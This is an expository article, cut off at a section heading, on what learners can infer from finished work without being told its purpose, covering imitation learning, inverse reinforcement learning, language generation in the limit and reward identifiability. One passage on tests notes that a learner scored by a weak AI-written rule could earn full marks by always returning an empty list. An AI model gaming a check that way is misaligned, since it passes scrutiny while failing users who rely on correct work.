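# Learning from finished artifacts without being told their purpose

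## What does it mean to learn from finished work alone?

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from work that people have already finished. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants learn to write by predicting one word after another in very large collections of text and program code. Other systems learn from engineering designs, plans or logs of expert driving. These collections mostly hold results. For example, a programmer saves the program but rarely the conversation in which a customer explained what it was for.

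With enough examples, a learner can come to produce things that look like the originals, but it may not learn what the originals were for. People face the same problem. Archaeologists and others have found more than a hundred hollow Roman dodecahedra, cast in copper alloy between the second and fourth centuries, with a round hole in each of the twelve faces and a knob at every corner. A competent metalworker could cast another one, but nobody knows what they were for. Programs are easier in one respect, since anyone can run one and see what it does, but that doesn't show what it was meant to do.

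### Artifact, semantics, function, intent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* gives the standard philosophical definition of an artifact as an object that someone intentionally made for some purpose. Programs, designs, plans and texts all fit this definition, but wood shavings do not, because the carver did not intend to make them. A bug is harder to classify because it is part of the program, but nobody intended it.

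The semantics of a program is the output it gives for each input. Two programs with the same semantics can have hardly a line in common, and changing one character can alter a program's semantics. An artifact's function is the job it has to do, and people judge its success by how well it does that job. Intent is what the maker wanted, including aims that the artifact serves badly or not at all.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* shows how a program's specification, its function and the customer's intent can differ. A customer asks for a phone app that filters out annoying calls from call centres. The developer turns the request into a specification: keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every few days, check each incoming call against it and block the matches. Suppose a call centre rents a new number this morning and its call gets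 through. The program has met its specification, and its semantics is what the developer intended, but it has failed at its function, which was to keep call centres out. The customer's intent may have been broader still, such as an undisturbed dinner, which no blacklist could guarantee.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's older entry *Artifact* (1999) similarly separates three comparisons: the character the maker intended with the object's actual character, the intended character with the purpose, and the actual character with the purpose. A blacklist app with a coding error fails the first comparison. The app in the example passes it and fails the other two. The purpose need not be the maker's, since a user may judge an object by how well it serves a different end. This is the main reason for distinguishing function from intent.

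Philosophers disagree about how far an artifact's function depends on its maker's intent. Karen Neander holds that a designer gives an artifact its function immediately, just by selecting it in the belief or hope that it will have some effect. Ruth Millikan holds that an established kind of artifact gets its function from its history, because people kept copying earlier examples for something they did. For new inventions, she appeals to the maker's intention. If Millikan is right, a large collection of programs gives a learner some evidence of function, because it shows which designs people kept and reused. But a single undocumented prototype may, on Neander's view, have a function that no inspection would reveal. Fertility talismans are a problem both for the historical account and for any account that looks only at what objects do, because makers have reproduced them for centuries for an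 effect the talismans do not have.

Even a stated purpose can be ambiguous. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reader keeps one copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another removes every number that occurs more than once and returns 1, 3, 4. Lahiri uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. A learner that has only the finished program has to infer what the user meant from what the program does.

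### Three ways of learning, and what each one is told

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation, or to each possible answer to a given question. The demonstrator is the person or system whose actions or artifacts serve as the examples. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes or answers, and researchers use it to represent a goal formally. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a very simple reward function that gives a correct answer 1 and an incorrect answer 0. The value of a policy is its average score over the questions it meets, which in this case is its accuracy. The paper also treats a whole answer as a single action, however long it is. This suits finished work such as a program, where the learner sees the final version but not the order in which its author wrote and revised it.

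Imitation learning means learning to act from a demonstrator's examples without seeing any reward. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, for which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give a short recipe. Collect examples, choose a type of model, choose a measure of the mismatch between the model's actions and the demonstrator's, and adjust the model until the mismatch is as small as possible. For text the usual measure comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the model that gives the training examples the highest probability. If the questions are x₁ to xₘ and the demonstrator's answers y₁ to yₘ, the learner picks the policy π that makes this product largest:

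π(y₁ | x₁) × π(y₂ | x₂) × … × π(yₘ | xₘ)

Next-word prediction is the same procedure, with the text so far as the question and the next word as the answer. Supervised fine-tuning also uses this procedure. It is the stage at which developers train a language model on questions paired with experts' answers.

That product doesn't measure whether an answer works. Suppose one in twenty programs in a collection contains the same counting error. A model that fits the collection perfectly will make that error one time in twenty. Joshi and colleagues argue that matching the demonstrator in this way is usually unnecessary. A problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad has a vast number of correct write-ups, differing in method, wording and punctuation, and a contestant needs to produce only one to get full marks. They instead want the learner to be nearly as accurate as the demonstrator, and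 they prove that maximum likelihood can fail to achieve this even when every example is correct.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same examples to infer a reward function that would make the expert's choices good ones. Gammelli and colleagues compare the two approaches on a robot that must learn to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes alone. The cloning robot learns to turn right at a particular junction but has no guidance at a junction the expert never visited. The IRL robot learns what the expert's routes have in common, such as higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and can then look for those features in streets it has not seen. Most IRL methods adjust the weights on the features so that the expert's choices score well, work out the best policy under the new weights, and repeat both steps until little changes.

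Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) receives no more data than behavioural cloning does, but it assumes that the demonstrator was pursuing a goal reasonably well, and it starts with a list of features that the goal might involve. This narrows the possible goals but doesn't reduce them to one, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including a useless one that scores everything zero.

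Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The learner acts, receives a score, and shifts its policy toward whatever scored well. For programming, developers can run each attempt against tests and use the results as the score. A test consists of an input and a test oracle, which specifies the correct result. Lahiri counts even one expected output as a small formal statement of what the user wants. The main difference from the other two methods is that a learner scored on tests gets someone's judgment of what the output should be, which a collection of finished programs lacks.

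The rulings can still be incomplete, since tests cover only finitely many inputs and more general rules can accept wrong answers. Lahiri describes an AI-written rule for finding the common elements of two lists, which required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled the rule strong, but an empty list always satisfies it. A learner scored by that rule alone could get full marks by returning an empty list every time.

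Developers often combine these methods, for instance by cloning first and scoring afterwards, so a finished model's abilities alone do not show which kind of information produced them.

### Rounding a price, rounding a refund

A shop's programs round prices down to whole cents, so a customer pays 234 cents for an item discounted to 234.5. Two rules give this result. "Floor" takes the largest whole number that does not exceed the amount, and "truncation" cuts off the fraction. The two rules agree on every price, since no price is below zero.

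Then the shop starts issuing refunds, which its programs record as negative amounts. On a refund of -234.5 cents, rounding toward minus infinity gives -235 and cutting off the fraction gives -234. The right answer is -235 if rounding was meant to favour the customer, who gets the extra half cent back, and -234 if it was meant to drop fractions. The learner can't determine which purpose was intended from past prices.

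Working programmers run into the difference between truncation and floor, which means rounding down. *bpo-45584*, a correction to the manual for the Python programming language, explains that truncation matches floor for positive numbers and rounding up for negative ones. The contributor had to search online for the distinction, according to the note that Waygood, Araujo and colleagues attached to the change. According to the manual for NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, some spreadsheet programs have a "floor" function that turns -2.5 into -2, while NumPy's gives -3.

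More data of the same kind does not help the shop's learner. Under behaviour cloning, both rules give every recorded result a probability of 1, so their likelihoods are equal whether there are a hundred prices or ten million. Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem with rewards. A reward for getting as close as possible to the exact sum in whole cents without exceeding it favours the same answer on every price as a reward for keeping the whole part and discarding the rest. Reinforcement learning can distinguish the two only if somebody has written a test that includes a refund, and that person had to know the purpose, or at least decide on one.

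The source code of the shop's programs shows what each program would do with a refund, but not what it should do. Suppose the programs store amounts in tenths of a cent and divide by ten. Whole-number division turns -2345 into -235 in Python and -234 in C. The programmer may have been thinking only of prices, in which case the language's designers chose the direction of rounding, and the choice doesn't reflect the shop's purpose. A comment, a telling function name or refund code from other shops could help settle what the program should do, but each of these is information beyond the prices.

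### Four senses of "recovering the function"

The claim that a model has learned what programs are for can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

In the most modest sense, a model has learned from finished work if it produces work that succeeds. In programming, the usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts is correct. The score depends heavily on k. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right one time in five on every task therefore scores 20% at pass@1 and about 89% at pass@10. The higher score shows that the model can produce correct answers, but someone or something else still has to find a correct one among the ten attempts.

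That requires the second ability, telling working examples from broken ones. A learner with this ability would reject a program that charges 235 cents for the 234.5-cent item, even if the program were tidy and looked like all the others. People find such judgements hard when they have only the code. Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time unaided, and 84% of the time with a tool that first asked them to approve or reject a few example tests. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the improvement came from making people decide particular cases, which suggests that part of the difficulty was working out what the code was supposed to do.

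A third sense is extending the work correctly to new conditions, which refunds can test. Both rounding rules work on prices, and either can be used to catch a program that overcharges, so a learner could have the first two abilities in full and still get refunds wrong. It could also get them right by luck, because its training happened to favour the right rule. A single correct extension is therefore weak evidence of the third ability, and a run of them across unrelated changes is much better evidence.

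In the last sense, learning a function means taking it as one's own goal. A burglar knows what a lock is for as well as a locksmith does, and could probably pick out faulty ones, without adopting that purpose. The older encyclopedia entry on artifacts describes Saint Bonaventure's thirteenth-century distinction between the author of a book and a scribe who copies it without changing anything. The scribe's copy may serve its readers perfectly, whatever the scribe thinks of the argument. In the shop, a system that had adopted the aim of favouring customers would, for example, object when a later billing step rounded the total back up, which no rounding program does. A system that merely knew the aim could predict that objection without raising it. Running the two systems' rounding code on prices and refunds would show no difference between them.

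## Can a learner produce good answers without learning what makes them good?

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from data, has an old model of learning from good examples alone. In this model, a "language" is any set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all programs that compile. An adversary picks one language from a list the learner knows, then reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The learner never sees a string from outside the language and gets no feedback on its own outputs. A learner given a collection of finished programs, without the rejected drafts, is in a similar position.

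In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked when a learner that sees only examples from a language can eventually name the right language and stick to it, which researchers call identification in the limit. Gold proved that no learner can do this for the whole family of regular languages, the simple kind that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families of languages allow it, and found that few do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's set-up but asked the learner only for new strings from the language. They proved that, for any countable list of infinite languages (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), a learner can do this without mistakes after some finite number of examples. Programs are finite texts, so one such list can include every infinite language that a program can recognise.

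### Why adding to a language is easier than naming it

Kleinberg and Mullainathan explain the difference using whole numbers instead of strings. Each candidate language is an evenly spaced sequence, such as 7, 12, 17, 22 and so on. Some sequences have a first number, and others run forever in both directions.

An adversary can defeat a learner that tries to name the sequence by revealing 0, then −1, then 1, 2, 3 and upward. The learner must eventually guess "every whole number from −1 up", because that may be the correct answer. The adversary then reveals −2 and continues counting upward until the learner guesses "from −2 up", then reveals −3, and so on. If the learner ever fails to make the next guess, the adversary keeps counting and the learner stays wrong. Otherwise, the adversary eventually reveals every whole number, and the learner changes its guess infinitely often. More generally,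 Angluin's criterion requires every language to have a finite "tell-tale" set of strings that is not contained in any smaller language inside it, and the set of all whole numbers has none.

A learner that has seen 7 and 12 can safely give 17, 22 or 27 as new members, because every sequence on the list that contains 7 and 12 also contains those numbers. The learner never finds out whether the spacing is 5 or 1, or whether the sequence has a first number.

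Sometimes no safe answer of this kind exists. In another example, Kleinberg and Mullainathan mix each upward sequence with an arbitrary finite set of stray numbers, so any sample might consist entirely of strays. A learner can still succeed by continuing upward from the two largest numbers it has seen, using the gap between them. Eventually all the strays have appeared and the two largest numbers belong to the sequence. From then on the learner's answers are right, though it can't tell when this point has come.

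For an arbitrary list, a learner that uses the first language that fits the examples so far can get stuck. If an earlier language contains the whole true language and other strings besides, no valid example can rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead look for what they call critical languages, which fit the examples and lie inside every earlier language on the list that also fits. Suppose the true language is number 50. Each of the 49 before it either contains all of number 50 or lacks at least one of its strings. The adversary must eventually reveal the missing strings, which rules out every language that lacks one. From then on, number 50 is critical, and any critical language further down the list lies inside it. The learner considers one more language at each step and answers from the last critical one it has reached. That may be the wrong language, such as number 80, but all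 of its strings also belong to number 50.

A learner can keep producing new sentences in a language even if its guess at the language is always too small, but that guess would be wrong if the learner had to identify the language.

### What valid output costs

The theorem for countable lists puts no limit on how many examples the learner needs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for a finite list, some fixed number is always enough to generate correctly, but there is no such number for naming the language, even with two candidates. If one language contains all strings and the other only those of even length, the adversary can show any number of even-length strings before showing one of odd length. A generator can produce even-length strings throughout, since they belong to both languages.

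The fixed number of examples can still be enormous. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in a paper also titled *Language Generation in the Limit*, calculate it from the overlaps between candidate languages. Suppose two languages have exactly 1,000 strings in common and the adversary shows all 1,000. Every new string lies outside at least one of the two languages, so any answer could be wrong. One more example would show which language is the right one. The learner therefore needs one more example than the number of strings in the largest finite overlap among its candidates.

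For context-free languages, which include nested brackets and much of the grammar of programming languages, no algorithm can compute how many examples are enough, even for two candidate languages. From any computer program, Arenas and colleagues build two grammars whose languages share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program halts after t steps. An algorithm that bounded the overlap would therefore reveal whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do. For regular languages, an algorithm can compute the number, but in the worst case it grows doubly exponentially with the number of candidates. For three languages over a two-letter alphabet, each recognised by a machine with ten states, the general upper limit is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ examples, and the paper constructs families that need close to this kind of limit. These are worst cases, and no adversary selects ordinary text, but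 they mean that the theorem alone cannot explain why language models learn from the amounts of data they get.

Valid output may also lack variety. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner draws its answers from smaller and smaller languages inside the true one, so they may cover a vanishing share of what it could have produced. Engineers call a similar fault in generative models mode collapse. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024), in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*, proved that some trade-off between validity and breadth is unavoidable. Its severity depends on how one measures breadth. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), a learner can cover half of the true language for every countable list of candidate languages, if coverage is averaged over longer and longer stretches of a fixed listing of the true language's strings. The trade-off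 returns under a local measure, where good coverage of one stretch cannot make up for gaps in another.

Limited memory reduces how much of a language a learner can cover more than it reduces the learner's ability to produce valid strings. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that remember only the current example. Such a learner can still eventually produce only valid strings for any countable list of possible languages, provided that no string keeps recurring forever and that the learner may answer with an infinite set of strings instead of a single one. But for the worst list of 11 languages, it can guarantee covering at most 1/252 of the true language.

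Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, applies the theory to programming and argues that a model can learn to write new valid programs from valid examples without identifying the rules they follow. Whether the new programs do their job depends on the set the examples come from. If the examples come from the set of programs that compile, the theorem guarantees only that the new programs will compile. It guarantees correct payroll programs if the examples are all correct payroll programs and that set is on the learner's list. Real collections contain programs for thousands of purposes, including faulty ones, but a user wants a program for one purpose, so a theory of that case has to include what the user asks for.

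### Assumptions about the demonstrator and about the answers

In Joshi and colleagues' setup, the learner gets m random questions, each with one answer from the demonstrator, but no scores. It then has to answer new questions from the same source. It succeeds if its accuracy comes within a chosen margin ε of the demonstrator's, though it may fail with a small probability δ because of an unlucky sample. Each answer is a single step, so errors can't build up over a long series of actions.

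Some assumption is necessary, since otherwise the correct answer to a new question could be anything. The usual one is that the demonstrator belongs to a known list Π of policies. Maximum likelihood then works well. If the demonstrator is always correct, the accuracy of the policy it selects falls short by at most

6 log(2|Π|/δ) / m

where |Π| is the number of policies on the list. If the demonstrator makes mistakes, the general guarantee is only the square root of this, so halving the margin takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Maximum likelihood achieves this by cloning the demonstrator's whole distribution of answers.

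Joshi and colleagues assume nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among answers. They assume that the true reward function belongs to a known list R, which they call the reward class. With a demonstrator that is always correct, their own method falls short by at most

(16 log₂|R| + 12 log₂(2/δ)) / m

With 1,024 possible rewards, about 4,500 examples are enough to get within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Squaring the number of possible rewards, to about a million, raises the number of examples needed to only about 7,700.

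When the demonstrator is always correct, assuming a short list of rewards is strictly weaker than assuming a short list of demonstrators. Giving each demonstrator a reward that accepts exactly the answers it might give turns any list of demonstrators into a list of rewards of equal or shorter length. Converting rewards into demonstrators can make the list much longer. Suppose a single reward accepts 11 answers to each of 100 questions. A demonstrator could use any selection of the 11 on each question, so there are more than 10³³¹ possible demonstrators, even counting only those that choose evenly among their selected answers. In programming, a list of demonstrators has to cover people's habits in naming variables and laying out code, whereas a list of rewards only has to cover which programs are acceptable.

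Cloning a demonstrator can be impossible even when answering well is trivial. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the reward counts both 0 and 1 as correct answers to every question. There are 2m equally likely questions, and the demonstrator has a fixed, arbitrary answer to each. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the questions and can only guess the demonstrator's answers to the rest, but either guess will be correct.

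### Two ways for maximum likelihood to fail

Maximum likelihood selects from a set of policies, so a designer has to decide which policies to include. A designer who knows only the possible rewards might include every policy that is always correct under at least one of them. Joshi and colleagues show that this set can be too permissive even with two rewards. In their example, one reward counts only 0 as correct for every question, and the other counts both 0 and 1 as correct. The first reward is the true one, so the demonstrator always answers 0.

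Every example fits both rewards. A maximum likelihood policy must answer 0 to the questions in the training data, since putting any probability on 1 would lower the likelihood. Its answers to other questions don't affect the likelihood, so a policy that answers 1 to every question it hasn't seen is also a maximum likelihood solution. If the learner has 1,000 examples and there are 100,000 equally likely questions, that policy is right at most 1% of the time. A learner that picks the first language that fits fails for the same reason, because correct examples cannot rule out a standard that is too lenient.

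The theorem shows that at least one maximum likelihood solution fails, but others are perfect, including the one that answers 0 everywhere. A practical training method that favours simple rules would probably find that one. Its success would then come from that preference, since the failing solution has the same likelihood.

A more cautious designer might include just one policy for each reward, which chooses evenly among the answers that the reward accepts. Joshi and colleagues have a counterexample to this too. Take a single question with 20 possible answers. The true reward accepts 11 of them and a rival reward accepts 10. Only one answer is acceptable to both, and the demonstrator always gives that one. The policy for the true reward gives it with probability 1/11, and the policy for the rival gives it with probability 1/10. After m examples the two likelihoods are

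(1/11)ᵐ and (1/10)ᵐ

so maximum likelihood selects the rival's policy, which is right 10% of the time. After 100 examples, the data are about 14,000 times as likely under the rival's policy as under the true one, so more data only makes the wrong choice firmer.

In this case there is no tie for a preference to break. The mistake is assuming that the demonstrator chooses evenly among correct answers. People have favourite ways of doing things, so this is a poor assumption about human work. If the set had included a policy that always gives the demonstrated answer, the learner would have chosen it, because its likelihood would have been 1. But a designer who adds policies to cover every possible habit ends up with the permissive set again.

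Joshi and colleagues do prove a limited guarantee for the smaller set. With enough examples, the selected policy gives at least one correct answer a probability of 1/κ or more on nearly every question, where κ is the largest number of correct answers to a single question under any reward on the list. This guarantee is very weak for an essay, because the number of acceptable wordings grows exponentially with length. They conjecture that a similar mismatch may be one reason fine-tuned language models sometimes disappoint.

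### A weighted vote among rewards

The learner can also take a vote instead of choosing a single reward. It considers every reward that fits the examples so far and gives the answer that the most rewards accept. In the example with answers 0 and 1, two rewards accept 0 and one accepts 1. In the example with 20 answers, two rewards accept the demonstrated answer and one accepts each of the other 19. So a plain vote is right in both cases where maximum likelihood can fail.

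It can be slow, however. Joshi and colleagues analyse a learner that answers each question and then sees a correct answer from the demonstrator, without finding out whether its own answer was also correct. Suppose there are 1,024 rewards, and all 1,023 false ones accept the same wrong answer to the first question. That answer gets 1,023 votes. The demonstrated answer gets 1,022, because two of the false rewards reject it. The learner therefore gives the wrong answer, and the demonstration eliminates only those two rewards. If later questions follow the same pattern, the learner makes 511 mistakes.

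To speed this up, Joshi and colleagues give every reward a weight, which starts at 1, and have the learner choose the answer with the most weight behind it. After each demonstration the weights change as follows:

- If a reward rejects the demonstrated answer, its weight drops to 0.
- If it accepts both the demonstrated answer and the learner's answer, its weight stays the same.
- If it accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's, its weight doubles.

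The learner doubles weights without knowing whether its answer was wrong, but whenever it was wrong, the true reward's weight is among those that double. In the example with 1,024 rewards, the true reward's weight is 2 after the first mistake, and the second question is a tie at 1,021 each. If the learner again picks the wrong answer, the true reward's weight rises to 4, and the correct answer wins the third question by 1,021 to 1,019.

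The proof that this always works quickly is short. In any round, let a be the total weight of the rewards that accept the demonstrated answer but not the learner's, b the weight of those that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstrated one, and c the weight of those that accept both. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so b + c is at least a + c, and b is at least a. After the update the total weight is 2a + c, which is no more than a + b + c, so the total never rises above its starting value of |R|.

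The true reward accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to 0, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it has reached 2ᴹ. One reward cannot weigh more than the total, so

2ᴹ ≤ |R|, and therefore M ≤ log₂|R|

With 1,024 rewards the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, however many questions it meets and whichever correct answers the demonstrator chooses to show.

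For an ordinary training set, the learner goes through the examples once and keeps every version of its weights. It answers each new question with a version picked at random. The learner made a mistake in at most 10 of the m rounds, so most versions are rarely wrong on new questions from the same source.

Even a learner that has stopped making mistakes may not know what makes an answer correct. In the example with answers 0 and 1, both rewards keep a weight of 1 forever. The learner answers 0 every time and never finds out whether 1 would have been acceptable. Joshi and colleagues stress that, unlike inverse reinforcement learning, their method does not need to recover the true reward, or even one that explains the demonstrations.

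### Imperfect demonstrators and several attempts

If the demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, the learner can no longer discard a reward because one demonstration scores badly under it. Joshi and colleagues handle this by adjusting the weights more gently. Their general guarantee then requires a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a learner with one attempt per question cannot, in general, produce good answers without learning what makes them good. In their example, a question has two possible answers, and only one is correct. The demonstrator gives the correct answer with probability 1/2 + 2ε. If ε is 0.01, the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, and the learner has to be right 51% of the time. Guessing at random gives only 50%, so the learner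 has to work out which answer the demonstrator slightly favours. Detecting so small a bias takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, or 10,000 in this case.

A learner that may give two answers can give both a and b. It is right every time without having seen any data. Chakraborty and Ma prove that the benefit extends well beyond this example. With k attempts per question, where k is at least 2, their method needs at most about

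(3 log|R| / log k + 3 log(1/δ) + 1) / ε

examples, however bad the demonstrator is. With 1,024 rewards, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this comes to about 4,000 examples for two attempts and 1,600 for 32. The saving from going beyond two attempts can disappear under a stricter test, in which the learner has to match the demonstrator under every reward on the list at once. The improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε remains.

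Joshi and colleagues had already found that extra attempts help when the demonstrator is always correct. With three attempts per question, the limit for 1,024 rewards falls from 10 mistakes to 5, counting a mistake only when all three answers are wrong.

The comparison favours the learner, because the demonstrator gets only one attempt. It also leaves out the work of choosing. The learner that gives both a and b has learned nothing about which is correct, so the user still has to pick one. Picking may be easy for a program with good tests or a proof that a computer can check, but for a bridge design or a business plan it may be most of the problem.

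### What the learner has to know beforehand

Both papers assume that the learner starts with a known, finite list of possible rewards that includes the true one. If the true reward is missing, the learner can fail without any sign of it. Suppose that in the example with answers 0 and 1, only 0 is correct, but the list contains only the lenient reward. Both answers then get the same weight, so the learner may answer 1 every time. Every demonstration of 0 still fits the lenient reward, so no amount of data exposes the error.

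The list also has to be short compared with the data. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but realistic lists are very long. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating the list as all the possible settings of a neural network that scores answers. With N parameters of 32 bits each, log₂|R| can be as large as 32N. For a network with a billion parameters, their bound would then require about ten trillion examples to get within five percentage points. Neural networks often learn from much less data than such counts suggest, so the bound may overstate how much they need. Computation is a more serious obstacle. A direct implementation stores a separate weight for every reward, which is impossible for a list of this size, and Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version as an open problem.

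Writing the list takes some knowledge of what the work might be for. In the shop that rounds prices, a designer who had thought about refunds could include one reward for rounding down and another for cutting off the fraction. Both would have equal weight after learning from past prices, so the vote would be a tie on the first refund of 234.5 cents. The guarantee wouldn't cover that refund, because it applies only to new questions from the same source as the old ones.

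## How much of a goal can be read off behaviour?

Unlike the voting method of Joshi and colleagues, IRL tries to find the reward function. This would be more useful, because a learner that knew the demonstrator's goal could work out what to do in situations the demonstrator never faced, such as a shop's first refund. The easiest case to analyse is one where the learner already knows how the demonstrator makes choices. People don't fit this case, because they make mistakes that nobody has fully described, but even here behaviour leaves much about the reward function undetermined.

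### From behaviour to a set of rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from a description of the demonstrator's surroundings. The description lists the possible states and actions and gives the dynamics, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. It also includes a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9, ten points received one step from now count as much as nine points received now.

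The learner then assumes a rule that connects rewards to behaviour, such as "the demonstrator always takes the best action". It uses this rule to predict behaviour under each candidate reward function, and keeps the candidates for which the prediction matches what the demonstrator did. Researchers call the remaining candidates the feasible set.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out this set for a demonstrator who always chooses optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the condition in a compact form. If R lists the reward for each state, a policy π is optimal exactly when every action a satisfies

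(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state onward under the policy. The condition compares following the policy now with taking action a once and then returning to the policy. If no such departure increases the total discounted reward from any state, the policy is optimal.

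A reward function that gives every state the same score makes the left side zero, whatever the policy. Someone who earns five points a minute everywhere gains nothing by going anywhere in particular, so all behaviour is optimal and observation cannot rule this reward out. Ng and Russell addressed this by preferring rewards under which the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, with a penalty on the total size of the rewards. This picks one member of the feasible set, but the preference comes from the designer, not the behaviour.

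### The switch and the lamp

A constant reward is easy to discard by hand because nobody would call it a goal, but choosing between two rewards that both look like goals is harder.

Suppose a lamp has a push-button switch. Pressing it lights the lamp for one minute, and otherwise the lamp stays dark. A man presses the switch every minute, all evening. A reward function that gives 1 for each press explains this, and so does one that gives 1 for each minute of light. Then an electrician reverses the wiring, so that the lamp is lit unless someone presses the switch.

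| | Press | Don't press |
|---|---|---|
| Old wiring, reward for pressing | 1 | 0 |
| Old wiring, reward for light | 1 | 0 |
| New wiring, reward for pressing | 1 | 0 |
| New wiring, reward for light | 0 | 1 |

Both rewards lead to the same action in every state under the old wiring, so no number of observed presses would distinguish them, but they lead to opposite actions under the new wiring.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this kind of difference S′-redistribution, where s′ stands for the next state. Let τ(s′ | s, a) be the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ differ by redistribution if, for every s and a,

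Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ τ(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

with both sums running over all next states. Only the average matters, so a reward can pay more for one outcome of an action if it pays correspondingly less for another. For an outcome that never happens, such as a press followed by darkness under the old wiring, it can pay any amount at all.

Reward can also move through time without affecting behaviour. In potential shaping, one assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward to

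R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long sequence of steps, each later state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, and the discounting makes the two amounts cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains. That amount is the same for every plan, so it doesn't change which plan is best.

For example, a woman can walk from home to the station directly or through a park. Suppose she gets an extra 90 points for entering the park and loses 100 when she leaves it for the station. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss counts as 90 at the moment she enters, so the change doesn't affect her route. An observer therefore can't tell whether she values the park for itself or only as a way to the station.

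Skalse and colleagues prove that, under two standard models of a demonstrator whose choices are somewhat random, two rewards produce identical behaviour if and only if some combination of redistribution and shaping turns one into the other. In the first model, the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. It takes action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the best total reward available after that action and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks better actions over worse ones. In the second, the demonstrator maximises causal entropy, which means it gets a bonus for keeping its choices varied. More rewards fit a demonstrator who never errs, because changing the reward doesn't affect its behaviour as long as the same actions remain best in every state.

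### Where the ambiguity is harmless

A learner does not need the true reward if every reward in the feasible set leads to the same decision. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is true of both kinds of noisy demonstrator when the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour then rank all policies in the same order. A robot that took over the switch under the old wiring would press it every minute, whichever of these rewards it had inferred.

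An optimal demonstrator gives the learner less information about its goal, because its behaviour shows which policies are best but usually not how the others compare. For example, a guest who always chooses tea shows that they like it best, but not whether to offer them coffee or water when there is no tea.

The guarantee disappears when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent steps right, it is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and steps in other directions slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of those three moves, and a second gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both give the opposite values for leftward moves and 0 for moves straight up or down, no behaviour on slippery ground can distinguish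 them. On dry ground, where a step goes in the intended direction, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

A small change can be enough. Skalse and colleagues consider all the actions whose outcomes differ, however slightly, between the old environment and the new one. Whatever values one names for those actions, they prove, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives the actions exactly those values in the new environment. Suppose the lamp keeps its old wiring, but a press now fails once in a hundred times. A reward of 1 for a press that works and −599 for a press that fails fits the old behaviour perfectly, because presses never used to fail. In the new conditions it values a press at

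0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 599 = −5

so the man should leave the switch alone.

Discounting causes the same problem. If the woman on her way to the station has a discount factor of 0.89 instead of 0.9, the 100 points she loses on leaving the park count as 89, and entering it gains her one point overall. If the amounts were a thousand times as large, she would gain a thousand points, which would outweigh almost anything else in the reward. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, for two rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for a reward and its exact opposite. For almost any change in the dynamics or the discount factor, the feasible set contains two rewards at distance 1 from each other in the new environment.

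These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but a learner with sensible preferences among rewards may still choose well. Hardly anyone would think of the −599 reward before the simpler ones.

### Limiting the rewards in advance

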